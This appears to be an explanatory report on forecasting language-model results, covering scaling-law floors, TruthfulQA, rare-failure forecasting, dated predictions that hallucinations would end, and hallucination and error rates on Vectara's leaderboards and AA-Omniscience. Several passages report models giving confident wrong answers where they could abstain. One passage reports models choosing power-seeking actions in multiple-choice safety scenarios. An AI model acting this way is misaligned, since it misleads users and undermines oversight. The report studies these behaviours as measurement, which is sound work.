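They then retrospectively predicted the result of the model trained with the most compute from models trained with less. For GSM8K, the forecasts were useful only if the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. With those models included, the relative error in −log(pass rate) levelled off at about 10%. If the true pass rate were 10%, that error would give a forecast of 7.9% or 12.6%. OpenAI's forecasts spanned a wider gap in compute, but they covered only problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

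The floor in this fit applies at most to Pythia's own data and methods, much as the speech recognition plateau applied to the methods used before deep networks. With one attempt per problem, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated *E₀* at about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or about 14%. But GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023, though OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in its training data.

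Forecasts from smaller models are mainly useful to a developer that is about to train a larger model with the same recipe. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but not if the data differ. Developers usually train a new generation on new data, and they also train it further after the text-prediction stage. Outsiders also rarely have access to the small models.

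### Trends that changed sign

Larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 explained that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

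Larger models are better at imitating their training text, which includes people's false beliefs. The test also put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage, because the researchers had removed questions that this model consistently got right. They also counted "no comment" and irrelevant answers as truthful, which helped small models, whose answers were less informative. However, larger models in other families were also less truthful than smaller ones, even though the questions had not been selected against them. On control questions with the same form but no misconception, larger models did better.

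Anyone who extrapolated this trend in 2021 would have expected the next, larger models to be even less truthful. Lin and colleagues suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text was more promising than making them larger. Results from newer models soon supported this. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and WebGPT, which could search the web, did better on the test, though both still scored well below the human participant. OpenAI later reported that further training had also made GPT-4 more factual. GPT-4 also reversed another declining trend, on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise regardless of its outcome.

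But training models to be helpful also led them to give more wrong answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 by OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project. They tested addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, with 15 phrasings of each type of question, and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. People checking the answers often overlooked the errors.

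The models also made unexpected errors, sometimes failing at sums as simple as 3913 + 92 even though they could add very long numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The newer models' answers did depend less on how the question was phrased, which is an improvement in one aspect of reliability.

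Both studies describe models that are now several years old, and the decline in avoidance has since reversed in at least some models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini, and one version of Gemini 4 rarely gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Whether avoidance rose or fell depended on how developers trained their models to handle uncertainty.

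There is also some evidence that newer models make fewer errors on easy questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on a narrow multiple-choice test, with errors concentrated in questions about probability and in areas where the science is still changing. On the hardest questions, models from different families often made the same errors, so model series from several developers may provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

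### Rare failures, from a small test to large-scale use

Another kind of forecast starts from a small test of one model and predicts what will happen when millions of people use it. Even if a model answers 1,000 test queries without a failure, its failure rate could still be almost 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 failures in a million queries.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating the probability *p* that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert this probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then fit a straight line to these points and extend it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line.

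Suppose that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and one query in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If that trend continues, the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have about a 0.2% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 100,000 about a 1.7% chance.

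The main test used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, the figure was 72%. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. The method was more accurate at forecasting how often a model would choose a harmful action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice scenarios, with an average error of five percentage points.

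These forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, and the later queries came from the same source as the test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example chosen because the error was large.

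A forecast can be too low because the riskiest scores rise faster than a straight line, or because the test contains no queries of a rare, risky kind. If one prompt in 1,000 is of that kind, a test of 250 prompts has a 78% chance of containing none, while 2,050 later prompts have an 87% chance of containing at least one. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance from the same instruction, so the queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

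Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to make the forecasts more accurate. In two artificial settings, this training cut the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 to 60. Training can therefore change how a model's risk grows with the number of queries, so a developer should not reuse the line fitted to one generation for the next.

The method takes a lot of compute when developers have to estimate small probabilities by sampling many responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, reduce the compute needed by repeatedly shifting samples towards partial responses that seem more likely to end in a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more accurate probability estimates as inputs to the forecasts. Neither approach would help if the test contained no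 queries of the risky kind.

### Language models as forecasters

Language models can also make the forecasts. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (November 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues gave models the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings, description and code, and had them predict the rest. The benchmark contains 682 real runs. A skill score of 0 means the forecast is no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it is perfect. The table also includes a separate test on research agents, which are AI systems that run experiments to improve a score.

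| Series to forecast | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| One run of a research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

On loss curves, the best language model's error was about a third of the no-change forecast's. On single runs of research agents from eight sources, no method beat the no-change forecast. An agent's best score so far stays flat for long stretches and then jumps, and the language models often predicted gains that didn't happen. A series of model releases may look more like these runs than like a loss curve, since it also has few values and occasional jumps.

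The language models forecast better when they were given data from other runs. Given several agents' runs on the same task, they predicted the median final score with a skill of about 0.34, roughly the same as a simple statistical method. On loss curves, adding complete curves from three related runs cut one model's error by 39%. These results support using other series to forecast a short one, as the cost researchers did.

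### A theoretical ceiling

In July 2026, Majumdar argued that every task has a reliability ceiling that no model can exceed, whatever its size. Let *H(Y)* be the uncertainty about the desired output *Y* before one sees the prompt *X*, and *I(X;Y)* the amount of uncertainty that the prompt removes, both measured in bits. The ceiling is:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)

If the uncertainty about the desired output is 10 bits and the prompt removes 8, the ceiling is 0.8. The proof relies on the prompt being the model's only input, so the model's output can't carry more information about the desired output than the prompt does. A larger model can make better use of the prompt but can't add information missing from it. In Majumdar's version of the loss formula, the floor *E* is the average uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known.

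Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more context could close and a permanent, subjective part. A complete mathematical problem has no gap. Factual questions and medical diagnoses have a gap that documents or further tests could in principle close. Creative writing has a permanent gap because the right output depends on the reader.

The proof is sound under its assumptions, but a model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely until the prompt makes one of them 90% likely, the prompt removes 0.53 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The ceiling, *R**, is then 0.53, although a model can answer correctly 90% of the time. The ceiling also depends on what counts as correct. It is low for a story if the model has to match one particular version, even though a reader might be happy with thousands of others. The theory treats the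 gap for factual questions as closable, so it gives no reason to expect a permanent minimum rate of factual errors, especially if models can abstain.

Majumdar also shows how errors can accumulate in long outputs. If each step has at least a 0.1% chance of an unacceptable error, an output of 1,000 steps has at most a 37% chance of being acceptable. This assumes that later steps can't repair earlier ones, but a model that checks its work can sometimes fix earlier errors. Majumdar accepts that checking helps, particularly with code, where many errors are visible close to where they occur. If a new generation halved the error rate per step, the limit would rise to 61%, so the argument doesn't imply that progress on long tasks must stop.

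The biggest problem for forecasting is that nobody can observe the ceiling directly. As indirect evidence, Majumdar shows that the leading models score about the same on most writing tests, well below the maximum, while on maths tests where they also score about the same, their scores are nearly perfect. But similar scores could also mean that the models share a method that has reached its limit, as speech recognition systems did before 2011. Disagreement between experts would be a better guide to the subjective part of the gap.

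## Predictions that hallucination would end by a given date

Since 2023, several AI executives and researchers have predicted that language models would largely stop making things up by a given date, while sceptics have replied that models never would. Error rates fell on several tests, but most of the forecasts did not specify which rate had to fall or how far. By contrast, when OpenAI used smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss, it said in advance what it would measure.

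### The dated forecasts

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Gary Marcus, a scientist who writes about AI, offered to bet $25,000 against it. According to Crovitz's *AI gets accurate*, Marcus later reported that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" to mean that a model still gets things wrong 20% of the time.

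Suleyman's forecast set a threshold but didn't name a test, so whether it came true depends on which test is used. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) ranks models by how often their summaries of articles contain unsupported statements. GPT-4, which was already on sale when he made the forecast, has a rate of 1.8% there. But on SimpleQA, where models answer from memory, OpenAI compared two 2025 models, o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, and both were wrong more than 20% of the time.

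Suleyman's own forecast for 2025, in *Agents of action*, was more modest. He predicted that hallucinations would not disappear entirely, but that people would fuss about them less and an AI would be at least as reliable as a search engine on most topics. Someone could test this comparison by putting the same questions to both, but Suleyman didn't say which topics counted.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in India in June 2023 that hallucinations would be in a "much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years, and that people would no longer be talking about them by then. O'Brien (2023) reported the remarks in an Associated Press article about experts who doubted that the problem could be solved. Altman's deadline was June 2025 at the latest, but in September 2025 OpenAI was still talking about hallucinations, which it called "stubbornly hard to fully solve", so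 that prediction was wrong. The prediction of a "much, much better place" is too vague to score, though Altman deserves some credit for it. On Vectara's leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude 2, from 2023, has a hallucination rate of 17.4%, compared with 4.4% for its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The big drop in wrong answers on SimpleQA came with the GPT-5 models, a few weeks after the deadline.

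In April 2024 Raza Habib, co-founder of the start-up Humanloop, said that hallucination could be solved "within a year". *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (Royle, 2024) describes Habib's reasoning. Before developers train a model on human preferences, its confidence in an answer is a good guide to whether the answer is right. Preference training spoils this match between confidence and accuracy, so developers only had to find a way to preserve it. A year later, o4-mini still guessed at nearly every SimpleQA question, so the date was wrong. But gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half of them. This is the kind of improvement Habib expected, although it doesn't show that Habib's explanation was correct.

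Crovitz, co-head of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. Almost any improvement would satisfy that prediction. Crovitz reasoned that developers sell their models to companies and governments that insist on accuracy. That is a good reason to expect progress, but it gives no basis for estimating how fast progress will be.

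The sceptics' claims were no easier to score. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that the problem "isn't fixable" because the technology doesn't suit the uses people propose for it. Her claim has no date by which to check it, and a falling error rate doesn't refute it. Taken literally, it is too strong, since OpenAI points out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though such a model is useless. Bender also predicted that the remaining errors would be harder for readers to notice. This is easier to test, because researchers could ask people to find the errors in answers from older and newer models.

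Marcus (2025), in *Review of past predictions*, predicted that hallucinations would continue to trouble generative AI in 2025. They did, but any hallucination rate above zero would have made the prediction true.

### A straight line to zero

One forecast specified a test, a number and a date. Nielsen (2025), in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, fitted a straight line to results from Vectara's leaderboard. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting hallucinations, gave each model about 1,000 short articles, mostly news, and asked for a summary based only on the text. A model that Vectara had trained to judge summaries then checked whether the article supported each one. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries judged unsupported, excluding articles the model declined to summarise.

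Jakob Nielsen, a usability specialist, found release dates for 72 of the 102 models on the leaderboard. The line through their hallucination rates fell by 3 percentage points a year and reached zero in February 2027. It was therefore at about 6% when Nielsen published it in February 2025, and at about 9% a year earlier, which is a fall of one third. If the rate instead kept falling by a third each year, it would be about 2.7% in February 2027 and would never reach zero.

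| February | Straight line | Constant ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| 2026 | 3% | 4% |
| 2027 | 0% | 2.7% |
| 2028 | −3% | 1.8% |

The constant-ratio forecast doesn't fall below 1% until mid-2029. It uses two points on Nielsen's line, and a curve fitted directly to the 72 models might fall faster or more slowly.

Nielsen warned that a regression line is not a true predictor, especially with data this scattered. Nielsen did not really expect zero hallucinations in 2027, but did expect them to be insignificant in most fields by then, and advised companies to start AI projects even if the models weren't yet accurate enough, since the models would improve while the companies worked.

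A second line, fitted to 62 models of known size, fell by 3 points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters and reached zero at about 10 trillion. Nielsen expected models to reach that size in about 2027, which matches the date from the first line. The two dates are not independent evidence, because both lines came from the same leaderboard. Nielsen also assumed that models grow a hundredfold every two years, or tenfold a year, so a fall of 3 points per tenfold increase is the same as a fall of 3 points a year.

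Hallucination rates also did not fall in a straight line as models grew. In Vectara's April 2025 results, the rates for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models fell from 25.2% with half a billion parameters to 2.8% with 7 billion. The three larger versions, with up to 72 billion, had rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. By Nielsen's line, the largest version's rate should have been 3 percentage points lower than the 7-billion version's, but it was 1.5 points higher.

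A trend line fitted to all the models is also a poor guide to the best ones. In April 2025, the hallucination rates ranged from 0.7% to 29.9%, with a median of about 4.6%. The leading models had almost no room left to improve, and much of the average decline came from developers whose earlier models had done badly.

### Forecasts for single developers

The old leaderboard can also be used to hindcast each developer's results, because Vectara tested old and new models on the same articles. For each of three developers, the table shows a forecast of one model's rate based on the four models before it. The rates are from the August 2025 version of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, and the constant ratio is the average over the three steps between the earlier models.

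| Earlier models | Rates | Constant ratio | No change | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 1.9%, 1.8%, 1.5%, 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% | GPT-5: 1.4% |
| Claude 2, 3 Sonnet, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4%, 16.3%, 4.6%, 4.4% | 2.8% | 4.4% | Claude 4 Sonnet: 4.5% |
| PaLM 2, Gemini Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Pro | 14.1%, 7.7%, 9.1%, 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 1.1% |

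The no-change forecast was closer in all three cases. For GPT-5 the difference was 0.2 points, or two summaries in a thousand, which is too small to be meaningful. For Claude the trend forecast was off by 1.7 points, probably too much to be sampling error. Nearly all of Anthropic's progress had come between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average ratio spread that one improvement over the whole series.

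These results depend on which models and settings one counts. GPT-5's rate was 1.4% at high reasoning effort but 4.9% at minimal effort. DeepSeek's rate rose from 2.4% for V2.5 to 3.9% for V3, and extending that trend gives 6.3% for V3.1. The actual rate was 5.5%, closer to the trend forecast than to the no-change forecast. But DeepSeek had also released an update of V3 in March 2025, with a rate of 8.0%. If that update counts as a generation, the trend forecast for V3.1 becomes 14.6%, and the no-change forecast is much closer.

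### The new test set

In November 2025 Vectara replaced the test, which the leading models had saturated. The new test set has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000. Some are far longer, and the set includes legal and medical texts and technical manuals. Vectara retested many existing models and found much higher hallucination rates for the leading ones.

| Model | Old test set | New test set |
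|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | over 10% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, by effort | over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.7% to 14.3%, by version | over 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. Nielsen's line would have been just below 4% at that time. GPT-5 and the other models in the table had not become worse, but adding the new results to the old chart would have made it look as if years of progress had been undone.

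Nielsen had also cautiously noted that the new reasoning models seemed to hallucinate less, based on o3-mini-high's rate of 0.8%. On the new test set, several well-known reasoning models had rates above 10%, while the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate of all.

Harder articles explain at least part of the increase, since Vectara found higher rates for long and complex texts. Longer summaries can raise the rate even if the error rate per sentence stays the same, because a single unsupported statement can make the whole summary fail. If each sentence independently has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, a five-sentence summary has a 1.5% chance of containing an error, and a 40-sentence summary has an 11% chance.

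Vectara also changed the prompt to prohibit inference, limit summaries to 20% of the article's length and supply a set sentence for declining. Vectara's detection model, which judges the summaries, has probably changed as well. The old results came from version 2.1, while DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's page about the project, listed version 2.3 in May 2026. Vectara could measure the new judge's effect separately by using it to score the old summaries.

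### Joining two versions of a test

The usual way to connect an old series to a new one is to run the same models on both tests. For each model, one subtracts the log-odds of failure on the old test from the log-odds on the new one. If the difference is about the same for every model, its average can convert the old results to the new scale.

Suppose three models fail on 2%, 4% and 8% of the old test and on 5.8%, 11.1% and 20.7% of the new one. For all three, the odds of failure are about three times as high on the new test. If the same ratio holds for an earlier model that failed on 16% of the old test, it would fail on about 36% of the new one. This estimate can be made even if the developer has withdrawn the model and nobody can test it again.

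Vectara's two test sets don't fit this pattern. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rose by a seventh, while the rate for gpt-oss-120b more than quadrupled. The two models also switched order, which can't result from adding the same constant to both log-odds. The new articles seem to test something the old ones hardly measured, such as keeping track of a long technical text.

A comparison across more models shows how inaccurate such a conversion can be. Vectara also runs a leaderboard called FaithJudge, on which a language model looks for hallucinations using examples labelled by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for 12 models. All 12 also appear on the old leaderboard under the same or nearly the same names, but Gemini 2.5 Pro appears there in two versions with different rates. For the other 11, the FaithJudge rate is typically 5.6 times the old one. The factor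 ranges from 1.3 for an updated DeepSeek-R1 (7.7% on the old leaderboard and 9.8% on FaithJudge) to almost 16 for o3-mini-high (0.8% and 12.5%).

Rates on the old leaderboard explain only about a tenth of the variation between models on FaithJudge. A model with a 2% rate on the old leaderboard should have a FaithJudge rate of about 11%, but the 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 52%. A forecaster would do better to ignore the old rate and guess the average FaithJudge rate, about 13%, which has an interval from 6% to 29%.

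When testers replace a saturated test, scores on the old test often convert poorly to scores on the new one, because much of the remaining difference between the leading models is chance. On the old leaderboard, o3-mini-high and GPT-5 at high effort differed by about six summaries in a thousand. Differences this small can't predict much about results on a harder test. Conversion works better if the models that take both tests range from poor to excellent, and if the tester switches before the best ones reach the top of the old test's scale.

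Even a good conversion between the old and new tests can be inaccurate for older models. Vectara did not retest those it thought few people still used, so a conversion based on its results would have to assume that these models respond to the new articles as recent models do. Developers may also have tuned recent models to the old test, which would make those models look worse on the new test than their predecessors' results suggest.

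The safest solution is to run the earlier generations on the new test and discard the old results. The weights of open models remain available, so anyone with enough computing power can do this years later. Testers have to run a closed model before its developer withdraws it. Otherwise the new series starts with the oldest model still on offer, and a forecaster may again have only two or three values.

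## Wrong answers to factual questions, from o1 to GPT-6 and Gemini 4

Models answer factual questions from memory, whereas Vectara gives them the text that their summaries have to match. Their error rate on factual questions therefore depends on how much they know and how often they guess when they don't know. Their knowledge has grown fairly steadily with each generation, but how often they guess has risen and fallen abruptly, so trend forecasts of wrong answers can be off by about a factor of two in either direction.

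### The reversal of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, the successor to its reasoning model o1, together with a smaller model, o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published the models' results on two factual tests in a system card, a document describing a new model's training and safety tests. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions with short answers.

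| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 answered more questions correctly than o1 but hallucinated twice as often. The system card defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. The rate is almost certainly the share of all questions answered incorrectly, because accuracy and hallucination rate never add up to more than 100%, and for o3 on SimpleQA they add up to exactly 100%. If so, o1 declined to answer 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 only 8%.

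For every hundred questions, o3 therefore gave 29 more answers than o1, 12 of them correct and 17 wrong. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 makes more claims, both accurate and inaccurate, although OpenAI added that the cause needed more research. The change was smaller on SimpleQA because o1 had already attempted 91% of the questions, so o3 could not guess much more often.

A forecast that assumed no change from o1 would have put o3's error share on PersonQA at 16%, half the actual figure. Someone who tracked only accuracy would have missed the rise in errors, because accuracy improved.

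A model's score can also change without a new release. o4-mini got 20% of the SimpleQA questions right in April 2025 but 24% in the comparison that OpenAI published that September. Sampling error on 4,000 questions is only about 1.2 points either way, so OpenAI had probably changed the model's version or settings.

### From the hallucination rate to the error share

AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. Models must answer without tools such as web search. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues found that all but three of the first models they tested gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

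The benchmark's hallucination rate covers only the responses that were not correct. These make up 1 − accuracy of the total, so multiplying by this share gives the error share:

error share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

The net score is the accuracy minus the error share. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. Its error share is therefore 0.43 × 0.86, or 37%, and its net score is 20, which matches the leaderboard.

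GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly. It answered 57 of every hundred questions correctly and about 37 wrongly, which is 0.65 wrong answers for every correct one. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* misread the rate as 86 wrong answers per hundred questions, divided 86 by 57, and reported 1.51 confidently wrong answers for every correct one.

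The error share is better than the hallucination rate for forecasting how often users will get a wrong answer, because the hallucination rate can rise even when wrong answers become rarer.

### Three graders and two sets of questions

The model that grades the test's answers has changed twice, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash graded them at first. Gemini 3 Flash replaced it in January 2026, when a new version of the index began, and GPT-5.6 Luna took over in August 2026. A stricter or more lenient grader can change the rates even if a model gives the same answers.

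In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published from the first version, added new ones, and corrected ambiguous or wrong questions. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

Removing easy questions affects the three rates differently. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20. If the tester removes 20 of the questions it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its error share rises from 20% to 25%. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because its calculation excludes correct answers. The new and corrected questions could still change the hallucination rate, but the switch to v1.1 should affect it less than the other two rates.

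Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy was 67% on v1 and 68% on v1.1, and its net score rose from 43 to 46. These figures imply hallucination rates of about 73% and 69%. Artificial Analysis says most models scored lower on v1.1, but Fable 5.1 scored higher, so subtracting the same number of points from every model's v1 score would not give its v1.1 score.

### OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6

An AI vendor's compilation of Artificial Analysis results lists the v1 accuracy and hallucination rate of six OpenAI models. The other two columns are calculated from these figures.

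| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.3% | 82.2% | 49.1% | −8.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 37.7% | 51.9% | 32.3% | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.3% | 81.2% | 45.2% | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 89.0% | 37.4% | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.4% | 92.2% | 37.4% | 22.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 62.6% | 51.3% | 19.2% | 43.4 |

The compilation's figures for the last two models agree with those of the tester, Artificial Analysis (2026), which reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. In the compilation, accuracy rises by 3.2 points, but the two accuracies round to 59% and 63%, which would explain the difference.

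The compilation's figures for GPT-5.5 are slightly higher than the 57% and 86% published at launch, probably because the grader changed in August. The difference hardly affects the error share, which is 37.0% by the launch figures and 37.4% by the later ones.

The compilation also can't consist entirely of launch figures, because it gives GPT-5.1 a net score of 5.4, while Jackson and colleagues ranked that model in November 2025 below Claude 4.1 Opus, which led with 4.8. The compilation is the only source for the GPT-5.2 figures.

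GPT-5.4 is missing from it. AIgazine reports that the model had an accuracy of roughly 50% and a hallucination rate close to 89%, which implies an error share of about 44.5% and a net score between 5 and 6. That score is plausible, since Artificial Analysis reported a 14-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which scored 20.

The models ran at different reasoning effort settings. GPT-5 ran at "high" when the benchmark appeared, GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", and the two newest models at "max", which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. The setting made little difference to GPT-6 Astra's net score, which was 44 at "high" and 43 at "xhigh" on a later AA-Omniscience leaderboard. It could matter more for the earlier models.

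With 6,000 questions, an error share near 37% has a sampling error of only about 1.2 points, so the jumps between GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are far too large to be chance. By contrast, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers equally often. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reported a higher hallucination rate for the newer model, but according to the compiled figures, the rate rose only because the model answered more questions correctly and left fewer unanswered.

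### Forecasting GPT-6 Astra from its predecessors

A forecaster in August 2026 could have used the error shares of the first five models in the table to predict the sixth. The logarithm of the error share had fallen by 0.27 over four generations, an average of 0.068, which means the share fell by about 6.5% each generation. Another fall of that size from GPT-5.6 Sol's 37.4% would give GPT-6 Astra an error share of 35.0%. The actual figure was 19.2%, a little over half the forecast.

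The interval was wide enough to contain the actual result. The four changes in the logarithm of the error share were −0.42, +0.34, −0.19 and almost zero, which gives a volatility of 0.32. With so few changes, the forecast-error formula used for technology costs gives a 95% interval from 11% to 109%, although an error share can't exceed 100%. The same calculation in log-odds gives a central forecast of 34.7% and an interval from 7% to 78%.

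Such an interval accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is too wide to be of much use. It would have included both a 10% error rate and a 75% error rate. By the forecaster's own calculation, there was about a one in five chance of a miss at least as large as the actual one.

Other choices would not have changed the result much. A straight line fitted to all five logarithms gives 35.4%. Adding GPT-5.4, at 44.5%, gives a random-walk forecast of 35.5%. The interval narrows to 15–82%, mainly because the forecast then draws on five past changes instead of four.

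The no-change forecast of 37.4% was slightly further off than the trend forecast. This is weak evidence for the trend, because any forecast of an improvement would have been closer. Over the four hindcasts possible with this series, the no-change forecast did better.

| Model to forecast | Constant ratio | No change | Actual error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.3% | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.4% | 45.2% | 37.4% |
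| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.1% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 37.4% | 19.2% |

The trend forecast was off by 12.3 points on average and the no-change forecast by 9.8. Most of the difference comes from GPT-5.2. The trend forecast for that model was based on only two earlier models and extended the sharp improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 lost about three quarters of that improvement.

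Separate forecasts of accuracy and the hallucination rate show that the GPT-6 forecast went wrong mainly on the hallucination rate. Accuracy had risen by an average of 4.8 points per step, which gives a forecast of 64.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 1.6 points too high. The hallucination rate had risen by an average of 2.5 points per step, which gives a forecast of 94.7%, but the actual rate was 51.3%.

If GPT-6 Astra had guessed as readily as GPT-5.6 Sol, its error share would have been 0.374 × 0.922, or 34.5%, almost the same as the 35.0% forecast. The trend was about right on how much the model would know, and nearly all of the gap between the forecast and the actual result came from how often the model guessed.

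A forecaster could have seen that such a drop was possible, because GPT-5.1 already had a hallucination rate of 51.9%, while the other four models were between 81% and 92%. With the accuracy forecast of 64.2%, the average rate of those four gives an error share of 31%, and GPT-5.1's rate gives 18.6%, which is within a percentage point of the outcome. Presenting both scenarios would have described the possibilities better than a single central value, though it was hard to judge how likely each was when only one model in five had the low rate.

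Adding GPT-6 Astra to the series changes the next forecast a lot. The average fall per generation becomes 17%, and the forecast for Astra's successor is 16%, with an interval from 5% to 51%. Checking that forecast would require a result on v1, which Artificial Analysis has replaced with v1.1. But Artificial Analysis compared 86 models when it launched v1.1, so a new series should be able to start with more than one or two values. Scores on the public questions also correlated almost perfectly with scores on the private ones, so outsiders can add older open models themselves.

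### Google and Anthropic

For Google's and Anthropic's models, Artificial Analysis published a net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate. The remaining figures can be calculated from these two using the identity. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net score of 33 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If its accuracy is *a*, then *a* − 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.33, so *a* is about 55%.

| Model | Test version | Net score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Error share |
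|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 4.8 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | v1 | 26 | 46% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 43 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 69% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | v1 | 33 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 54 | 59% | 11% | 5% |

A different model graded each of the three Claude results on v1. Published scores are also rounded, so the calculated hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5.1 could be off by about four points.

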